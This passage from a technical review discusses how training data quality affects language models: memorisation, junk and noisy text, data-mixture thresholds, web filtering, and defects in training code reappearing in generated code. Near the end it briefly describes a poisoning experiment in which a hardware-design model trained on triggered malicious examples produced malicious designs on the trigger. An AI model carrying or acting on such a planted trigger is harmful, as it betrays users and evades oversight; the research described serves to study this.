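Exact matching misses copies with small changes. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model had zero probability of reproducing a passage exactly but about an 86% probability of producing a version within five small edits. Looser matching can also pick up chance resemblances, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts a near-copy as evidence only if it is long enough that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation.

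Model size and repetition seem to make memorisation more likely. Larger models memorised more of the books, and Merrill and Elazar found that models predict an n-gram better the more often it appears in the training text. In the study of near-verbatim copying, Llama 2 models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. This may be because the web contains more copies of *Gatsby* and more quotations from it, but the comparison doesn't test that.

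The same model can copy some text and recombine what it learned from other documents. Cohere's models seem to have relied on pages containing the answer for many facts, and on pages explaining a method for calculations. Models are more likely to memorise wording that is repeated in their training data, and they learn a procedure more easily from many different examples of it. Whether a model copies or recombines doesn't determine whether its output is good, since it can reproduce a correct proof word for word or combine two misconceptions in a new sentence.

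## What poor text costs in pretraining, and when filtering it out helps

Poor text makes pretraining less efficient even if none of it shows up in the model's answers. Training uses computing time on every token, so each page of junk takes time that could have gone to a better page. A network also has a limited number of parameters, and storing information about junk may leave less room for everything else. Developers can compensate by training longer or using a larger network, but both require more computing power. Whether they should filter out poor text therefore depends on how much computing power they have and how much good text would remain.

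### Junk text and room for facts

In a 2024 paper from the series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a network can hold. They invented people with six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained networks similar to GPT-2 on short biographies of them. Recording which of 300 universities a person attended takes log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits, and a whole biography takes 47.6. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks of very different sizes all held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters can store about 4 million biographies. After 100 exposures, the networks held 1 bit per parameter.

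The researchers then mixed junk into the biographies. Only an eighth of the new training text described people the network was supposed to learn about. The rest consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the network to learn anything about them. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, so training took eight times as long, yet the network stored as little as a twentieth of what it had stored about the same people without the junk. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, it stored a third as much as in the original run. With 1,000 exposures, which took 80 times as long as the original run, it still stored about 23% less.

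The junk text mainly slowed down learning. It can't have used up the network's capacity, because the network learned almost none of the facts about the people in it. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because a network soon predicts such text well, after which the text hardly changes its parameters.

Labeling the useful text prevented most of the damage. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the network stored half as much after 100 exposures as it did without junk. Without the token, it stored only a twentieth as much. After 300 exposures, the network trained with the token matched the run without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page. The researchers didn't specify that the token marked useful text, so the network must have learned this from the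 training text. Source labels can therefore speed up learning as well as give users a way to steer the output.

Ordinary web junk probably does less harm than this experiment suggests. The junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones, so without the label only the person's name distinguished them. Spam and broken pages often look very different from an encyclopedia article.

### When good text is too small a share

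A network can also learn almost nothing from good text if it makes up too little of the training mixture. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational content. They had the networks complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

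Networks with 70 million parameters completed almost none of these sentences correctly when 320,000 biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Once the biographies' share passed 30%, accuracy rose steadily. For networks with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at shares up to 30%, then jumped to 80% at a share of 40%. Accuracy jumped similarly when the network was enlarged and the mixture kept the same, and in an experiment where the small part of the mixture taught networks to calculate the slope of a line.

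Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter network on 512 billion tokens from a mixture that was 20% biographies. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the network's accuracy remained near zero.

They explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A network has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the average loss most. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss by 0.001 per token on web text, or 0.003 per token on biographies. If biographies make up 20% of the mixture, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 for web text and 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0006 for biographies, so the capacity goes to web text. At 30%, the gains are 0.0007 and 0.0009, so it goes to biographies. The threshold in this example is 25%. Repeating the whole mixture doesn't change the proportions, which is why the extra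 training achieved so little.

A larger network has already learned the most useful regularities of web text, so extra capacity helps less there. If the gain on web text falls to 0.0005, the threshold drops to 14%. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls predictably as networks grow, for both invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia. A developer who tests a data source on a small network may therefore see no benefit, even though a larger network would learn a lot from it. This matters because knowledge-rich sources are usually a tiny part of pretraining data. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, web pages supplied more than 95% of the tokens and Wikipedia less than 0.1%.

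Allen-Zhu and Li's networks recovered most of their losses with longer training, but these networks did not. This is probably because the junk biographies contained almost nothing a network could learn, so they didn't compete for its parameters for long. Web text always contains more to learn. The competing text doesn't have to be poor, since FineWeb-Edu is already filtered.

### Random noise

Random errors in training text do less lasting damage than one might expect. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2 networks with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's original training data. They replaced up to half of the tokens the network had to predict with random ones, but left the preceding text clean. They also trained longer on the noisier data so that every network saw the same number of correct tokens. With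 half of the predicted tokens randomized, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

Peng and Jin call this increase modest, but it means that the network gave the right token about half its previous probability on average. Nearly all of it follows from the way training works. If half of the tokens are random, a network that fits the data perfectly halves the probability of each correct continuation, which adds −log 0.5 = 0.69 to the loss. The same calculation explains most of the increase in a second experiment, in which the number of training steps stayed the same and noise took the place of correct tokens:

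| Random tokens | Loss on clean text | Increase | Increase expected from lower confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | | |
| 9% | 2.98 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Lower confidence of this kind hardly matters at low temperature, because the network spreads the lost probability over about 50,000 tokens. The rest of the increase, at most 0.1, better measures what the network failed to learn.

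The noise did make training harder. When half of the tokens were random, training didn't converge until the researchers averaged each update over 12 times as many tokens. Random errors push the parameters in different directions, so they mostly cancel out when averaged over enough tokens.

Systematic errors don't cancel out, as Peng and Jin confirmed with image classifiers. They mislabeled half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier was still right 85% of the time when they chose the wrong labels at random, but only 41% of the time when each wrong label was the next class on the list.

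A network should handle noise that fills a whole document more easily than scattered wrong tokens. After a few meaningless words, it can predict that more will follow, without becoming less confident about ordinary text. Mohri and colleagues report that Ru and colleagues (2025) added randomly generated integers to the training text and found only a small drop in performance.

A short preparatory stage can reduce the harm further. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences generated by 1,000 small artificial networks with random parameters. These sequences look like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones. They then pretrained the models on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, with some sequences replaced entirely by random tokens.

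At 15% noise, first training a 1-billion-parameter network on 65 million artificial tokens let it reach the usual final loss with 49% fewer tokens of ordinary text. Starting with random tokens instead made almost no difference, and starting with more text from C4 helped only slightly. The advantage of the artificial tokens grew with the proportion of noise. Guo and colleagues also found it when they divided real web pages into cleaner and noisier sets, and it was larger for the noisier set.

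The benefit seems to arise during the later, noisy pretraining, when the prepared networks gradually relied less on earlier corrupted tokens to process other corrupted tokens. This suggests that the harm from noise depends partly on a network's starting point, so cleaning the text isn't the only way to reduce it.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

Researchers use scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a term for quality:

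L(N, D, Q) = A/Nᵅ + B/(Dᵝ Qᵞ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the quality of the text, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The researchers trained a small network on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens from C4 at seven levels of quality. They lowered the quality by replacing half of the tokens in some documents with random ones, and Q was the proportion of documents left intact.

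For this network, B is 1,441.5, β is 0.396, γ is 0.401 and E is 3.439. The network's size never changed, so E also includes the term for the number of parameters. With 1.03 billion clean tokens, the predicted loss is 3.439 + 0.390 = 3.83, and the measured loss was 3.82. If half of the documents are corrupted, the 0.390 term is multiplied by 2^0.401 = 1.32, so the predicted loss is 3.95, which matches the measurements.

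When half of the documents are corrupted, the network must be trained on 2^(γ/β) = 2.02 times as many tokens to get back to a loss of 3.83. Doubling the text restores the original number of intact documents, so the corrupted documents contributed almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were genuine.

The amount of text that effectively counts depends on γ/β, which is 1.01 here, so it falls in proportion to quality. Subramanyam and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding from a γ below 1 that models are more robust to corruption than standard theory predicts. In their second experiment, on English-to-German translation, γ/β was 0.69, so corrupted sentence pairs kept some of their value, perhaps because the researchers blanked out words instead of replacing them with wrong ones.

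The law also shows what a filter can achieve. Suppose a developer has 2.06 billion tokens, half of them in corrupted documents. One pass over everything gives a loss of 3.83. A perfect filter leaves 1.03 billion clean tokens, which give the same loss in half the computing time. If the developer uses the time saved to train on another 1.03 billion clean tokens, the loss falls to 3.74. If no more clean tokens are available, filtering saves time but doesn't improve the model.

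In this formula, poor text adds the same amount to the loss whatever the size of the network. Subramanyam and colleagues never varied the size within a task, so their experiments couldn't have detected an effect of size. Other evidence suggests that poor text harms larger networks much less.

### How web filters work

Most filters apply simple rules to the form of a document, and some also use a classifier. Mohri and colleagues tested five on a sample of Common Crawl:

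| Filter | Documents it keeps | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Those that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Those that also survive the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

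None of these filters checks whether a document is true. The English filter rejects a good encyclopedia article in French, and the stop-word filter may reject a useful table of measurements. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that automatic filters can misclassify rare but useful documents as poor.

Filtering still helps at ordinary budgets because the web has far more text than most developers can use. The version of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues sampled contains 240 trillion tokens. The full DCLM-Baseline collection keeps about 1% of the original and still has 3.8 trillion. A developer with enough compute for only 1 trillion tokens has to leave out most of the text anyway, and even a crude filter is likely to yield better text than random sampling.

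Benchmark scores can make a filter look better than it is. Mohri and colleagues report that Saada and colleagues (2025) found that filtering with a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Gao (2021) found that very strict filtering can make models worse. He suspected this was an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people select for it.

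### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues also tested the opposite situation, in which text is scarce and computing power is not. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied each of the five filters to it separately. They then trained networks of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data until improvement leveled off or they reached their computing limit. They scored each network by its average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model.

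The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of all six datasets when computing power was limited, but the best when there was enough of it. Networks with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger networks reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a network with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Scores on three benchmarks of easy questions followed roughly the same pattern, but with more noise.

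After 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, the loss of the 15-million-parameter networks on the unfiltered sample was still falling, but it showed no sign of dropping below the results for the first four filters in the table.

Unfiltered text did better partly because there was more of it. The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which a large network can soon memorise. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample still did better with large networks and long training.

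The rejected text also wasn't all badly written. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, presumably including many good pages in other languages. The experiment shows that large networks can learn something useful from text that filters reject, but it doesn't separate the effect of poor writing from the effect of text that merely failed a rule.

Mohri and colleagues also tested text that was clearly poor. In one version of the experiment, they added documents made of 10,000 invented words, such as "hqovl" and "wesqae", in random order. In another, they added real web pages with the words shuffled. Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest networks, but the damage shrank as the networks grew.

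After about 11 billion tokens, networks with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with shuffled pages than without them, as long as the added text was less than eight times the size of the original sample. Networks given eight times as much hadn't caught up by the end of training, although their loss was still falling. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so a network can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected if they keep appearing on the same pages.

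Shuffled text did cause one lasting problem at the very start of a document, where there is no context to show whether the words will be in order. On the first token, the network trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage over the one trained without them. Mohri and colleagues don't expect a larger network to solve this, but they consider the harm small because most uses of a model involve longer texts.

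### Why large networks can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues explain their results with the simplest kind of neural network, one that multiplies its input by a matrix. The rank r of the matrix limits how many independent patterns the network can represent. They assume that each kind of text has inputs that don't overlap with the others, so the network can always tell which kind it is reading. The lowest possible error is then

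Σ σⱼ² (for all j above r) + noise

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the importance of each pattern, in descending order. The network learns the r most important patterns, and the sum is the error from those it has to leave out.

Suppose there are two useful patterns with σ² of 4 and 1, and a junk pattern with σ² of 2. A network of rank 2 learns the useful pattern with σ² of 4 and the junk, which leaves an error of 1 on the useful text. Without the junk, it would have learned both useful patterns. A network of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk adds no error. This is much like the knapsack account of the mixture thresholds, in which capacity is limited and learning some text leaves less of it for the rest.

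The assumption that inputs don't overlap could also explain why source labels helped Allen-Zhu and Li's networks so much. Useful and junk biographies looked alike, but labels gave the networks a way to process them separately. The theory shows one way large networks could absorb junk, but language models are far more complicated than the theory's one-layer network and may not do it this way.

False statements in ordinary prose can't be separated this way. A page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page about capitals, so more capacity only helps the network learn the mistake. Mohri and colleagues show that, in their simplified model of a large network, filtering improves the answer to a question only if it keeps a larger share of the relevant documents that answer it correctly than of those that answer it wrongly.

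For example, suppose 60% of the relevant documents give the right answer. If a filter keeps 10% of these and 5% of the others, 75% of the remaining documents give the right answer. But if the filter selects for polished writing and the mistake is more common in polished articles, it might keep 5% of the documents with the right answer and 10% of those with the wrong one. The share with the right answer then falls to 43%. When nearly all documents already give the right answer, as they did for the exam questions Mohri and colleagues checked, even a very good filter can raise that share only slightly.

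### How much computing power it takes

In practice, unfiltered text beats filtered text only after a great deal of training, and the training needed grows faster than the amount of text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, Mohri and colleagues needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat the best result with RefinedWeb filtering, about three passes over 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model did better with unfiltered text for the smallest sample but not for the largest.

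From these results, they estimated how much computation it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens to beat training on their RefinedWeb version. Two projections, one for training on 600 tokens per parameter and the other for four passes over the text, both gave about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That is about 2,000 times the largest estimate they cite for an existing model, 5 × 10²⁶, and about 10 times the 10²⁹ operations in a forecast they cite for a single training run by 2030.

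Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a network of about 17 trillion parameters. Training would pass over the whole collection about 40 times. The largest network in the experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the largest sample had 10 billion tokens, so the projection extends the trend far beyond the tested range.

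The experiments also used only dense networks, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas many current models activate only some of them at a time. Developers normally change the data mixture during training and fine-tune the models afterwards, but Mohri and colleagues did neither. Their small samples contained fewer duplicates than all of Common Crawl would, and little AI-generated text because the pages date from before 2023.

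The results for and against filtering are mostly compatible once we account for computing power and the supply of text. A developer who can process only a small part of the available text should choose the best part. But a model learns less from each further pass over the same text, so after several passes, text that a filter rejected may be worth more. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes, as well as Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that repeating high-quality text can beat adding lower-quality text when computing power is limited.

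Most developers of general models are still far from the point where they should stop filtering Common Crawl altogether. Developers training a large enough model for a language or subject with little text could reach that point much sooner. Loosening the filter may also become worthwhile well before removing it does.

Filtering could still help a network learn rare facts. Cutting Common Crawl to 2.1% of its tokens makes any source that survives intact about 48 times more common in the mixture. Without the filter, a small knowledge-rich source could fall below the threshold that Gu and colleagues found. Larger networks have lower thresholds, but the average loss in the filtering experiments wouldn't show whether a network had stopped learning rare facts. A developer could keep the unfiltered web text and repeat the knowledge-rich source often enough to stay above the threshold.

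### Rewriting instead of discarding

Developers can also shorten text while keeping its facts. Gu and colleagues suggest rephrasing knowledge-rich text compactly and adding the new version to the original. If rephrasing cuts a biography from 120 tokens to 30, the same amount of training text can mention each person four times as often. Storing a fact then lowers the loss more, which can lift the fact above the threshold.

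They achieved a similar effect by discarding some of the good text at random. In the earlier example, storing biographies lowered the loss by 0.003 per token, and biographies had to make up 25% of the mixture before the network learned them. If the developer removes half of the people but keeps the biographies' total share of the mixture the same, each remaining person appears twice as often. The reduction in loss doubles to 0.006 per token and the threshold falls to 14%, so a network that learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of the mixture can now learn many of those that remain. Both methods helped networks memorise far more biographies, invented ones and real ones from Wikipedia, without reducing their general abilities.

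Varied wording also helps networks store facts and answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li report that networks stored slightly less when each biography always appeared in the same words. They had earlier found that such networks could reproduce the biographies but answer almost no questions about them, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Several differently worded versions of a page can therefore be more useful than the same number of identical copies.

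These experiments rewrote text that was already factually correct. Rewriting a poor page is harder, because better prose doesn't add missing facts or correct false ones. The rewriting model could also misread many pages in the same way and turn scattered mistakes into a systematic error.

If rewriting works well, it could delay the point at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice. Mohri and colleagues expect this if synthetic text adds to the supply of good text and a model can still learn something from poor text. But if poor text helps mainly by keeping a network from memorising a small dataset too closely, they think synthetic text could be better at any budget.

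## How defects in training code reappear in generated code

Defects are easier to trace from training data to output in code than in prose, because the same software can check the training code and the generated code for the same faults. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model on millions of Python functions and another on the same functions minus those with detected faults. They then compared the code the two models wrote.

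### Training with and without the flagged code

The functions came from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code. The researchers kept functions with an English description, dropped tests and placeholders, and put the rest in a standard layout. This left 4.4 million functions for training and another 551,641 whose descriptions and opening lines served as prompts.

To find faults, the researchers used Semgrep, a static analyser, which reads code without running it and looks for known bad patterns, such as a database command that a program assembles from pieces of text. They used 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep can't tell whether a function matches its description, and it misses any fault that no rule covers, but it takes far less work than checking code by hand. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on the quality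 of training code and generated code, mentions an audit in which people spent about 108 hours on 333 samples. At that rate, one person would need about 90 years of full-time work to check 551,641 functions.

Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the training functions and found syntax errors in another 0.84%. About half of the issues were poor practices, such as opening a file without naming its character encoding or sending a web request with no time limit. About 20% of the flagged functions had security flaws. These percentages depend heavily on the tool. Siddiq and colleagues had earlier used a different analyser and found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three other datasets. The most frequent problems they found were bad indentation and overlong lines, which the standard layout had already removed from the functions Semgrep checked.

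The model was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which its developers had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Improta and colleagues also tested it without their own fine-tuning:

| | No further training | Trained on all functions | Trained on clean functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Output with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
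| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A difference of one percentage point is one or two problems, so cleaning the data did not measurably reduce correctness.

One prompt described a function that hashes the ID of a vehicle listing. The model trained on everything used MD5, an old algorithm that Semgrep flags as insecure, while the model trained on clean functions used SHA-256. Both functions matched the description. Whether MD5 is a real weakness here depends on what the hashes are for, which an analyser can't determine from a single function.

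Cleaning reduced some faults more than others. Multiplying the reported percentages by the number of issues shows that lapses in good practice fell by 75% and maintainability issues by 71%. Security issues fell by 45%, from about 5,000 to 2,800, and correctness issues by 32%.

The clean training set contained nothing that Semgrep had flagged, so the remaining 2.16% must have come from something else. Some may come from pretraining, since removing bad examples from the last stage doesn't erase earlier ones. The model may also make mistakes of its own. Maintainability problems made up 65% of the issues in the output of the model trained on everything, compared with about 20% in its training data. Most of the difference came from two faults that people rarely commit. The model left out the parentheses that tell Python to call a function, and it wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the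 same thing. These look more like failed attempts at good code than imitations of bad code. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

Semgrep both chose which functions to remove and scored the output, so the result is little evidence about faults that Semgrep has no rule for. The researchers checked 400 flags by hand and confirmed 97.75%, so false alarms were rare, but this check did not measure how many faults Semgrep missed. They also did not test removing the same number of functions at random, though this is a small worry because a random cut of 6% would be very unlikely to reduce the flagged output by more than half.

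Flaws in pretraining data may have a different effect. The training functions had at most 1,024 tokens each, including the prompt, so together they amount to no more than about 0.2% of the data DeepSeek-Coder was pretrained on. Since the model changed this much after so little training, it had probably already learned both the better and the worse way of writing many of these functions. Removing flawed code from pretraining could have a smaller effect if later training overrides it anyway, or a larger one because the model might never learn the bad patterns. However, such a model might be worse at recognising insecure code when asked to review it.

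### Which links rest on experiments

He and colleagues sorted the links that researchers have reported between defects in training data and defects in output. They counted 101 links in 67 papers, and 61 of the links concern correctness. The counts measure how much attention a link has received, not how strong it is. These are the links in which a defect in the training code itself is the suspected cause:

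| Training code that is ... | Output that is ... | Papers | Best evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, broken or obsolete | incorrect | 14 | Experiments that removed code with syntax errors |
| vulnerable | insecure | 10 | An experiment with planted code; audits for ordinary flaws |
| slow | slow | 4 | Training on pairs of fast and slow solutions |
| careless about errors | fragile | 2 | An experiment that changed several things at once |
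| hard to read | hard to read | 2 | Training on simplified code; four people rated 50 outputs |
| badly structured | badly structured | 1 | The researchers' interpretation |

The review counts the study by Improta and colleagues only in the first row of the table, for the small drop in syntax errors. The study also provides controlled evidence about security and maintainability, so those links have more support than the table shows.

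Several studies offer weaker evidence linking training data to output, because they measured the output and guessed at the cause. One found that generated code handled errors and odd inputs at least as well as human code in 94.2% of the cases its annotators judged. The researchers suggest that the model had learned good habits of input checking from its training data, but they didn't test this by changing the data. In a study of efficiency, the best open model's programs took on average 2.59 times as long to run as the reference solutions. The proposed explanation, that the fastest solutions are rare in training code, is plausible, but the study didn't test it either.

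Obsolete code is a special case because it was correct when somebody wrote it. Python 2 had a module called `urllib2` for fetching web pages. The module no longer exists in Python 3, but a model that learned from old files may still call it. Deleting the old files helps only if the corpus also contains enough examples of the replacement. In a benchmark of the programming language Rust reported by He and colleagues, models solved 56.1% of the tasks within their prior knowledge and 32.5% of those outside the scope of their training.

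Some filters also remove code that isn't defective. In one study, leaving out long files improved scores on short tasks when computing power was limited, but the advantage disappeared with more training, and the model was worse at handling long files. Mohri and colleagues similarly found that filtering web text helped mainly when computing power was limited.

### Selecting code by its likeness to a task

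The best-known early attempt to train on good code was phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 6 billion tokens of web text selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a high score for a model of its size at the time. But the score doesn't isolate the effect of selecting good data, because phi-1 also learned from text written by a much larger model and was trained further on coding exercises.

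Wei, Han and Samdani (2024), in *Arctic-SnowCoder*, measured the effect of each step separately. They pretrained a model of the same size on 500 billion tokens of code with only basic filtering, after which it solved 14.0% of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. They then used a classifier to select the best 12.5 billion tokens of the same corpus and trained the model on these four times, which raised the score to 21.3%. Finally, Llama-3.1-70B wrote new code files based on the selected ones, and training on 5 billion tokens of these files raised the score to 28.0%.

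The second step added no new text, so its gain came from selection, repetition or simply more training. A separate test with 10 billion tokens distinguishes these better. The classifiers differed only in what they had learned to count as good, and the table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises:

| Further training on | HumanEval | MBPP |
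|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17.1 | 33.9 |
| random code from the corpus | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| code selected for educational value | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| code resembling a set of high-quality files | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| code resembling those files or answers to coding instructions | 22.0 | 40.2 |

More training on random code made the model slightly worse, so selection mattered. But selecting for educational value lowered the MBPP score further than random code did. The most successful classifier was trained on answers to programming requests, which look a lot like the solutions in the benchmarks. Wei and colleagues conclude that high-quality data is data that resembles what the model will have to do. This rule is useful to a developer who knows the task, but "quality" in this sense is weak evidence that the selected code was well written.

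They also suspect that the educational standard used for phi-1's training data favours textbook-style problems. Phi-1.5, the successor to phi-1, scored higher than their model on HumanEval+ (31.7% to 28.0%) but lower on BigCodeBench (14.3% to 19.4%), which has more practical programming tasks.

### Rewriting code

In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the presentation of training code matters separately from the ideas in it. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo give the variables in competition programs descriptive names and then split each program into small functions. They kept a new version only if it passed the same tests as the original, and they obtained one for 94% of the 98,582 programs in their larger dataset.

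Researchers fine-tuned the open model CodeLlama-7B on different versions of the same programs and tested it on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of tasks from programming websites. It solved 18.7% after training on the originals, 19.2% when the programs had better names, and 22.7% when they were also split into functions. Training on about 15% of the restructured programs worked as well as training on all of the originals. Since the programs passed the same tests before and after they were rewritten, the improvement came from the way they were written. Splitting them may have helped because many problems use the same small functions, such as a binary search, which appear more often in the training data once they stand alone.

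GPT-3.5 could tidy many programs that it couldn't have written. When the researchers asked it to solve the training problems from scratch, it found correct solutions to only about half of them. CodeLlama solved 21.1% of the introductory problems after training on those solutions.

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, compared filtering with rewriting in pretraining. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and continued its pretraining for about 50 billion tokens in each run, 16% of them code, changing nothing but the code. The raw material was 41 million Python files, which they processed in four steps:

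1. They removed the files that didn't compile, about 10% of the total.
2. They removed another third because an analyser that checks coding standards rated them below 7 out of 10.
3. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the rest to follow Google's style guide, with clear names, comments and error handling.
4. The same model rewrote them again so that each file could run without missing parts. It also replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into instructive examples.

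The two filters together added one or two percentage points on HumanEval, the style rewrite added seven to nine, and the last step added five or six. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the code that the smaller model learned from, and it added its own algorithms in the last step. Much of the gain may therefore be knowledge that the weaker model learned from the stronger one and that was not in the original files.

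The style rewrite also lowered the MBPP score by about 10 points. Fujii and colleagues explain that the MBPP tests call functions by unconventional names, but the model had learned to use standard ones, so the tests' calls failed. They treated this as a flaw in MBPP and dropped the benchmark. But a programmer whose project has its own naming conventions could have the same problem.

Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, put five methods side by side. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on differently treated versions of the same data, and used the method of Improta and colleagues as their example of cleaning. These are the average results on APPS:

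| Method | Treatment of the training code | Problems solved | Maintainability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.80% | 58.44 |
| Augmentation | Adds variants that behave the same | 9.15% | 56.25 |
| Selection | Keeps the 20% with the most consistent style | 9.45% | 63.30 |
| Cleaning | Removes code that fails or has serious warnings | 9.70% | 61.11 |
| Refactoring | Tidies the formatting | 10.00% | 58.64 |
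| Synthesis | Uses new solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.15% | 55.05 |

Synthesis also led on the other two benchmarks, and no combination of two methods consistently beat it. The differences among the other methods were small. On one benchmark of 122 test problems, augmentation, cleaning and refactoring each helped a model solve less than one additional problem on average. Selection did about as well as the rest with a fifth of the data.

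Synthesis seems to produce less maintainable code, but the measure is crude. The index is

100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln N) / 171

where V grows with the number of operators and names in the program, C counts the independent paths through it, and N is the number of lines. Programs that were 43% longer would account for the whole drop from 58.44 to 55.05, even if they were just as easy to work on. The index also ignores what names mean. The three-line database function with variables called `d`, `n` and `r` would score well on it, simply for being short.

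### Why code can pass its tests and be insecure

The same function passed its test while leaving the database open to SQL injection. Tests check a few inputs that somebody thought of, usually ordinary ones, while security depends on every input an attacker could send. If one input in a million exposes a flaw, eight random tests have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. An attacker needs only one such input and can search for it.

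Selecting training code by whether it passes tests can increase the share of vulnerable code. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are insecure, and 90% of the insecure solutions pass the tests. Only 80% of the secure ones pass, because careful input checks sometimes reject an unusual but valid input. Then 53% of the solutions that pass are insecure.

An analyser can catch some of the defects that tests miss. He et al. cite a manual check of one such analyser, which has 189 rules for detecting insecure code. Of the code it flagged, 96% was insecure, and it found 79% of the insecure code of the kinds it covered. At those rates, in a corpus with 100,000 insecure functions of those kinds, it would miss 21,000 and wrongly flag about 3,300 secure functions.

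Early research on the security of generated code mostly examined commercial tools such as GitHub Copilot. Improta and colleagues point out that the companies don't publish their training data, so researchers couldn't tell whether an insecure suggestion came from insecure training code. In one comparison in the review by He and colleagues, Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version of code more often than the repaired one. This is consistent with Copilot imitating its training data, but some code may be hard for both people and models to get right.

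Experiments with planted flaws show that models can learn insecure code from examples. Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on small datasets with different proportions of vulnerable functions, and the share of vulnerable output rose faster than the share in the training data. In another experiment, researchers trained a model that writes hardware designs on data that included malicious examples, each with a trigger in the prompt. The model then produced the malicious design when a prompt contained the trigger. Both experiments concern attacks, so they don't show how many flaws in everyday output come from ordinary training code. The 45% drop in security issues after cleaning is more direct evidence on that question, but it covers only one small model and one stage of training.

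Sun and colleagues' tests of coding agents showed that newer models still write insecure code. But those tests measured the influence of a project's existing code, and no outsider can run the corresponding experiment on the models' training data.

Some vulnerable training code is simply out of date. He and colleagues describe an audit that found 19,944 file versions in training corpora with known vulnerabilities that newer versions fix. A developer could replace these with the repaired files without finding the flaws first.

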